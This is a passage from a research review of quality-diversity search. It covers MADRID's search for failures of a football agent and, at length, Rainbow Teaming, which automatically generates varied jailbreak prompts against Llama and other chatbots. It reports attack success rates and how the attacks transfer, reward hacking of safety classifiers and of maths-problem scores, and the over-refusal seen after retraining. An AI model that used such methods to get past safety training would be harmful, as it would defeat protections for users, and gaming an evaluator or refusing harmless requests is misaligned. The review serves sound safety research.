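Suppose a reference policy and TiZero are equally good on a level. In each run, the reference policy does one goal better a quarter of the time, one goal worse a quarter of the time, and equally well otherwise. The true regret is zero, but the average of four runs will be 0.75 or more about 3.5% of the time. If the search tries 100 such levels in one cell, there is a 97% chance that at least one will average 0.75 or more, and the archive will then contain what looks like a serious weakness.

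This is a known problem with MAP-Elites. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) warn that when an algorithm tests each solution only once, most of the final archive can consist of lucky solutions that are worse than they look. The problem also gets worse over time because, as Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extract-QD Framework*, only an even luckier solution can replace a lucky one.

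The most common remedy is to average over a fixed number of runs, as MADRID does. This reduces the problem, but a stored solution is never tested again. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) describes an earlier method that keeps several solutions in each cell and lets any new solution replace one of them, so a lucky score doesn't keep a solution there permanently. Flageat, Huber and colleagues instead use a quarter of their tests to recheck solutions already in the archive. On standard tasks, this did at least as well as the best earlier method for each.

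Researchers can check any archive by retesting every stored solution after the search. Earlier studies ran 50 new tests per solution, and Flageat and Cully ran 512 in their 2023 paper. Samvelyan and colleagues do not report such a check, so the 90% and 70% figures are probably too high, though nobody knows by how much.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of the results. The targeted baseline could also keep lucky scores, yet MADRID overtook it. If high scores were only luck, altering a high-scoring level would work no better than generating a new one. Chance also cannot put a level in the wrong cell, because the ball's starting position is exact, unlike robot features that come from noisy sensors. Some of the failures, such as the constant sprinting, are habits that anyone can see in the videos.

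Individual scores deserve more suspicion. The highest score the researchers single out is 1.75, on a level whose neighbours in the archive mostly had similar, lower scores. The reference policy was checkpoint 48, apparently the last one saved and so probably very similar to TiZero. Such a large gap between two similar policies could mean that TiZero's play is fragile in that position, or that it had four bad runs. A simple control would be to add TiZero itself as a reference policy. Its true regret against itself is zero on every level, so any high scores in those cells would show how much luck had inflated the archive's scores.

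### Unrealistic positions and shared blind spots

These positions may also never occur in a real match. MADRID places players at random and then moves them by small random amounts, and its score does not favour positions that a real game could produce. Random placement can easily put attackers behind the defence, for example, which gives TiZero many more chances to make an offside pass than usual.

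Samvelyan and colleagues can fairly call these failures mistakes, since they set out to test TiZero in unfamiliar situations, and a position where a weaker policy succeeds is at least playable. To show that the mistakes matter in matches, they would also need to count how often TiZero reaches similar positions in full games.

Their paper discusses a different kind of attack that avoids this problem. Tony Wang and others trained opponents against KataGo, a leading Go program, and these opponents beat it more than 97% of the time, though amateur players could easily beat them. The opponents had to reach winning positions through legal moves, so the weakness they found could come up in a real game. MADRID is simpler to apply because it does not have to train an opponent, and it maps many weaknesses. But it needs a simulator in which researchers can place the players anywhere.

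The reference policies limit what MADRID can find. Apart from errors due to chance, regret measured against a reference policy is a lower bound on true regret, because the best possible policy would do at least as well as the reference. High measured regret is therefore evidence of a mistake, but TiZero may also be playing badly where measured regret is low. If TiZero and all 51 reference policies make the same mistake, MADRID cannot detect it. This is a real risk because 48 of the 51 are earlier versions of TiZero, with the same inputs and much of the same training.

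MADRID uses a varied collection of reference policies because different policies may be good at different levels. The three scripted bots add some of that variety and were especially useful for exposing TiZero's poor passing and its hesitation before shooting. Researchers testing another target would first need to find suitable reference policies. For TiZero, one of its developers, Shiyu Huang, supplied the checkpoints.

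The opponents are also fixed. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) list MADRID among methods that explore only one side of a contest, so the results depend on which opponents the experimenter picked. Their alternative, GAME, finds varied strategies for one side, selects some of them as opponents, then searches for varied ways to beat those. They have tested it on Pong and two chasing games, all far simpler than 11-a-side football.

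Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on the levels they found for future work. It is unclear whether practice on these levels would teach TiZero the offside rule in general or only fix those particular cases, and whether it would make TiZero worse elsewhere. Samvelyan did try retraining in Rainbow Teaming, which applies the same kind of search to language models.

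## Rainbow Teaming: the same search applied to language models

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this by rewording them. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find such weaknesses. Human testers are slow, and automated methods often find one trick that works and repeat it with small changes. MADRID had used quality-diversity search to tackle the same kind of repetition in football, and Samvelyan had the idea of applying it to language models. In his thesis he describes the result, Rainbow Teaming, as directly inspired by MADRID. He led the project with Sharath Chandra Raparthy and Andrei Lupu.

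Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, kept the outline of MAP-Elites and replaced its parts with text and language models:

| | MADRID | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the archive stores | Levels | Prompts |
| What defines a cell | Ball position and reference policy | Features of the prompt, such as topic or length |
| How a new candidate arises | Small random shifts of players and ball | Rewriting by a language model, the mutator |
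| What decides whether it stays | Estimated regret | Another language model, the judge, compares two answers |

They also changed the order of the steps. MADRID moves the players first and then checks which cell the new level belongs in. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first and tells the mutator to write a prompt for it. This way the mutator cannot neglect whole categories, and the search can concentrate on cells where the current prompt works badly. If F(z) rates the prompt in cell z from 0 to 1, the chance of picking that cell is proportional to

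e^(−F(z)/t)

With t = 0.1, the value in the safety experiments, a cell rated 0.5 is about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 0.9. The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign and, as written, would favour the cells that need the least work. No separate classifier checks whether the mutator followed its instructions, so a prompt may not have the features of its cell.

### A worked example with trivia questions

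One version of Rainbow Teaming looks for trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, a chatbot from Meta with seven billion parameters. A version ten times larger, called the oracle, answered the same questions. The archive sorted questions by topic (ten categories), question word (who, what, when or where) and length (ten ranges).

In the following example, the final question and both answers come from the paper, but the steps leading to them are invented. Suppose the archive already holds the question "Who led the first voyage around the world?"

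1. Rainbow Teaming draws this question as the parent. It also picks a cell to fill: arts and entertainment, "what", 52 to 60 characters.
2. The mutator changes one feature at a time. For the topic, it writes "Who commands the ship in the novel *Moby-Dick*?" For the question word, it writes "What ship is in the novel *Moby-Dick*?" That is too short, so it lengthens the question to "What was the name of the ship in the novel *Moby-Dick*?"
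3. A filter compares the new question with the parent and would discard it if the wording were too similar.
4. The target answers "USS Enterprise" and the oracle answers "Pequod", which is correct.
5. The judge checks that the question is factual and that the oracle's answer is better. Both hold, so the question enters the archive with a score of 1.

If the judge had objected, the question would have received a score of 0.1 and entered its cell only if the cell was empty. The search could then have used it as a starting point for a better question, as MADRID does with weak football positions.

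The oracle serves the same purpose as MADRID's reference policies, but it is stronger than the target, whereas they are weaker. Like them, it can miss a weakness, because the search overlooks questions that both models get wrong in the same way. The judge can also be too lenient. One successful question asked where "the famous equation" for the strength of a celestial body's gravity was first proposed. The target answered "Galileo" and the oracle answered "Cambridge". The target was plainly wrong, since Galileo is not a place, but the judge had instructions to reject vague questions, and this one is vague.

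Samvelyan and colleagues compared the search with a baseline that wrote every question from scratch. Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the archive with an average score of 0.91, while the baseline filled 90% with an average score of 0.79 and performed worst on short questions.

### Searching for unsafe answers

The main experiments looked for prompts that draw harmful answers. Samvelyan argues in his thesis that every prompt has a safe reply, even if only a refusal, so the distance between the model's answer and a safe one is a kind of regret. The experiments therefore needed no oracle and avoided MADRID's difficulty of finding good reference policies. The measure works for requests that deserve a refusal, but it cannot detect when a model wrongly refuses a harmless one.

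The archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten styles of attack. Llama 2 70B was both the mutator and the judge. The judge was given the target's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, but not the prompts, and picked the more harmful answer. It voted several times with the answers in different orders, because language models can favour an answer for its position. Each run lasted 2,000 iterations and handled prompts in batches, so it generated tens of thousands of candidates for the 100 cells.

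By the end of the search, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B, according to GPT-4. The rate was about the same for Llama 3-Instruct 8B, 98% for both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least 90% for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Like MADRID's percentages, these attack success rates cover only prompts that survived a long search, so they do not show how often ordinary users would get an unsafe answer. They also date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

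Luck is less of a worry here than in MADRID. The archive keeps a prompt based on a single stored answer, so some prompts could survive because the target happened to answer unusually badly. But when Samvelyan and colleagues tried the final prompts on their targets again, 90% to 96% of them worked, according to Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Each prompt had four tries and needed only one success, which raises that figure, but most of the weaknesses were clearly repeatable.

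Many of the prompts also worked on models that the search had not targeted, though on average they were about half as successful there as on the original target. Prompts found against Llama 3 worked 82% of the time on Mistral and 66% on GPT-4o, a commercial model whose inner workings OpenAI does not publish. Prompts found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. It seems that a search against a weak target can succeed without finding strong attacks.

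### Keeping the prompts different

The cells do not guarantee variety, because one prompt can fit several categories with only slight changes. The similarity filter in step 3 therefore discards any candidate that scores above 0.6 against its parent on BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. The filter removed about 24% of candidates. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive's self-BLEU, which measures how alike its prompts are, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search copied its best prompts from cell to cell. Since the filter compares a candidate only with its parent, similar prompts can still reach the archive by different routes.

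Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps revising a prompt to get one particular harmful behaviour from the target. They used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 such behaviours. With the same mutator model, Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts and PAIR produced 2,000. Each prompt again had four tries.

| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
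| Successful prompts, by JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours covered, by the same classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Successful prompts, by Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours covered, by Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming did better on every measure, with half as many prompts. But only 0.8% or 6.6% of its prompts succeeded, depending on the classifier, far below 90%. In the main experiments, the search could use any request in a risk category that worked, whereas here it had to produce a specified behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to that.

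### How far to trust the judges

The eightfold gap between the two classifiers also shows how much the results depend on which one grades the answers. To check their evaluators, Samvelyan and colleagues had four of the paper's authors label 100 answers as safe or unsafe. The humans judged 70% of the attacks successful, GPT-4 66% and Llama Guard 77%. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while the humans agreed with one another 83% of the time.

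The AI evaluators therefore agreed with the humans nearly as often as the humans agreed with each other. This is a lower standard than it sounds, because two people who each labelled a random 70% or so of the answers unsafe would agree 58% of the time. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little.

An evaluator that agrees with humans on a sample can still fail when a search is optimising against it. The researchers tested this with a version of Rainbow Teaming that had no judge and replaced a stored prompt whenever Llama Guard rated the answer to a new prompt as more likely to be unsafe. This version scored higher than the original on Llama Guard but lower on GPT-4, and its prompts also looked worse to the researchers. The search had raised Llama Guard's scores without producing better prompts, a failure known as reward hacking.

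A score also has a maximum, so once a prompt reached a probability close to 1, almost nothing could replace it, and the archive stopped changing. A judge that compares two answers can always prefer a worse one, so the original version kept improving its prompts after every cell held a successful attack. Llama Guard still had a small role in that version, because its probabilities supplied the ratings F(z) that steer the search towards weak cells. GPT-4's figures are therefore more independent than Llama Guard's.

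In a third application, Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that led models to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The judging method of CyberSecEval, a security benchmark, both guided the search and graded the results. It rated 100% of the archive as malicious for all four target models, while human experts put the figure at 92% to 94% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones.

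### Retraining the target

The researchers then used the prompts to repair a model. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 prompts, and held back three of the 15 archives for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote safe refusals to the other 1,200 prompts, and the small model trained on these pairs. Samvelyan and colleagues report the following results:

| | Before | After |
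|---|---|---|
| Attack success on 300 held-back prompts, by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Attack success on the same prompts, by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench, by Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a full new search | 92% | 39% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The fall to 0.3% was measured on held-back prompts that came from the same kind of search as the training prompts, with the same risk categories and styles, so it doesn't show that the model resists other attacks. The new search is a much harder test because it adapts to the retrained model, and it still found successful attacks for 39% of the archive. The retraining therefore made the model considerably safer but left it vulnerable. The PAIR result is encouraging because PAIR works differently, but PAIR had succeeded only 14%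 of the time before the retraining, so the result is limited evidence that the protection extends to other kinds of attack.

Retraining hardly changed the chatbot's general ability, and a model that rates helpfulness gave it nearly the same score as before, 0.513 against 0.518. But the training data consisted entirely of prompts to refuse, and the researchers did not report how often the retrained model refuses harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a known risk. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 2 its original standing instructions, which stressed safety, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to 51% without retraining. Meta had already withdrawn those instructions because they made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

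### Use on Llama 3

Meta later used Rainbow Teaming in developing its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built them, lists the method as one of several for generating extra adversarial prompts for safety training. According to the paper, most of the safety data came from people working for outside vendors. Meta also added "borderline" prompts, which resemble attacks but deserve a helpful answer, so that the models would not learn to refuse everything suspicious. The Llama 2 experiment had not included such prompts.

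Samvelyan writes that Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve Llama 3, from version 3.1 onwards. Meta did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the method's prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed.

Meta's human testers found weaknesses that this kind of archive would miss. Conversations over several turns generally produced more harmful output than single messages, and mixing languages made unsafe answers more likely. Rainbow Teaming tested single prompts in categories that its designers had fixed in advance. Its grid shows which combinations of those categories have no prompt, but not which categories the designers left out. Each run also took around two days on a large computing cluster and 14,000 calls to language models, with four of every seven calls going to the judge. Each call processed a batch of prompts.

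### Later versions

Samvelyan ended his thesis by proposing improvements: discovering the archive's categories automatically, keeping several prompts in each cell, evolving the mutator, using panels of judges, and getting feedback from real environments. Other researchers have since tried some of them.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) stores several prompts per cell and replaces the judge's comparisons with scores, which require less computation. The paper reports 10,418 distinct prompts against Rainbow Teaming's 100, and an attack success rate of 95.55% against 54.36% on Ministral-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The prompt counts are a lopsided comparison because Rainbow Teaming's grid has only 100 cells. The success rates are more informative, and the 54% suggests that the original results may not carry over to other models and set-ups. But the figures come from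 the developers of the rival method, and scoring led to reward hacking in the 2024 experiments. A fair test would grade both sets of prompts with an evaluator that neither search had used.

Others have changed what the search looks for. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, aim to generate a varied set of attackers. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search over strategies instead of prompt wording. Each cell is labelled with a strategy, which helps defenders sort the attacks they need to defend against but makes the search space smaller.

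*T-MAP* (2026) extends the method to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as other software. Because an agent can do harm through its actions as well as its text, T-MAP's judge evaluates the whole sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and results to determine whether the tools achieved the harmful goal. This is close to the feedback from real environments that Samvelyan had proposed.

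### Repeated rounds of search and training

Samvelyan proposed alternating search and retraining many times, so that a model keeps finding its own weaknesses and learning from them. He and his colleagues completed one round. The second search still had a 39% success rate, so another round would have had many weaknesses to train on. The result doesn't show whether the rate would keep falling with more rounds or whether the model would become less helpful. Samvelyan expected the approach to work beyond safety too, in coding, mathematics and tool use.

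He has since helped to test the idea in mathematics. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, with Samvelyan as a co-author, had a language model write new problems by altering existing ones, then trained a smaller model on them. The smaller model, Gemma-2-9b, tried each problem 16 times. If it reached the intended answer in a share p of its attempts, the problem's quality was

1 − p if 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.9, and 0 otherwise

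This score resembles the learnability score for training levels, except that it is highest for the hardest accepted problems rather than for those the learner solves half the time.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing which problems to alter. The quality-diversity version sorted problems by the mathematical skills they required and altered the best of each kind to make new ones. The simplest version altered only the original 7,500 problems. Quality-diversity search produced the most varied training set, with about 3,000 combinations of skills, compared with 2,000 for the simplest method. But the simplest method trained the better model, raising accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 38% to 47%, while quality-diversity search reached 44%. The simplest method also did best on AIME, a harder competition that the problems were not modelled on.

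Havrilla and colleagues suspect that faulty problems are part of the reason. If the intended answer to a problem is wrong, the smaller model will rarely match it, so the problem looks difficult and gets a high score. A search that builds on its highest-scoring problems then produces more faulty ones, while the simplest method always starts from sound originals. This is another case of reward hacking, and it is a serious obstacle when each round of generation builds on the last. Variety itself was not the cause, since training on a more varied selection of the data improved the model's results on unfamiliar tasks, though not on problems like the originals.
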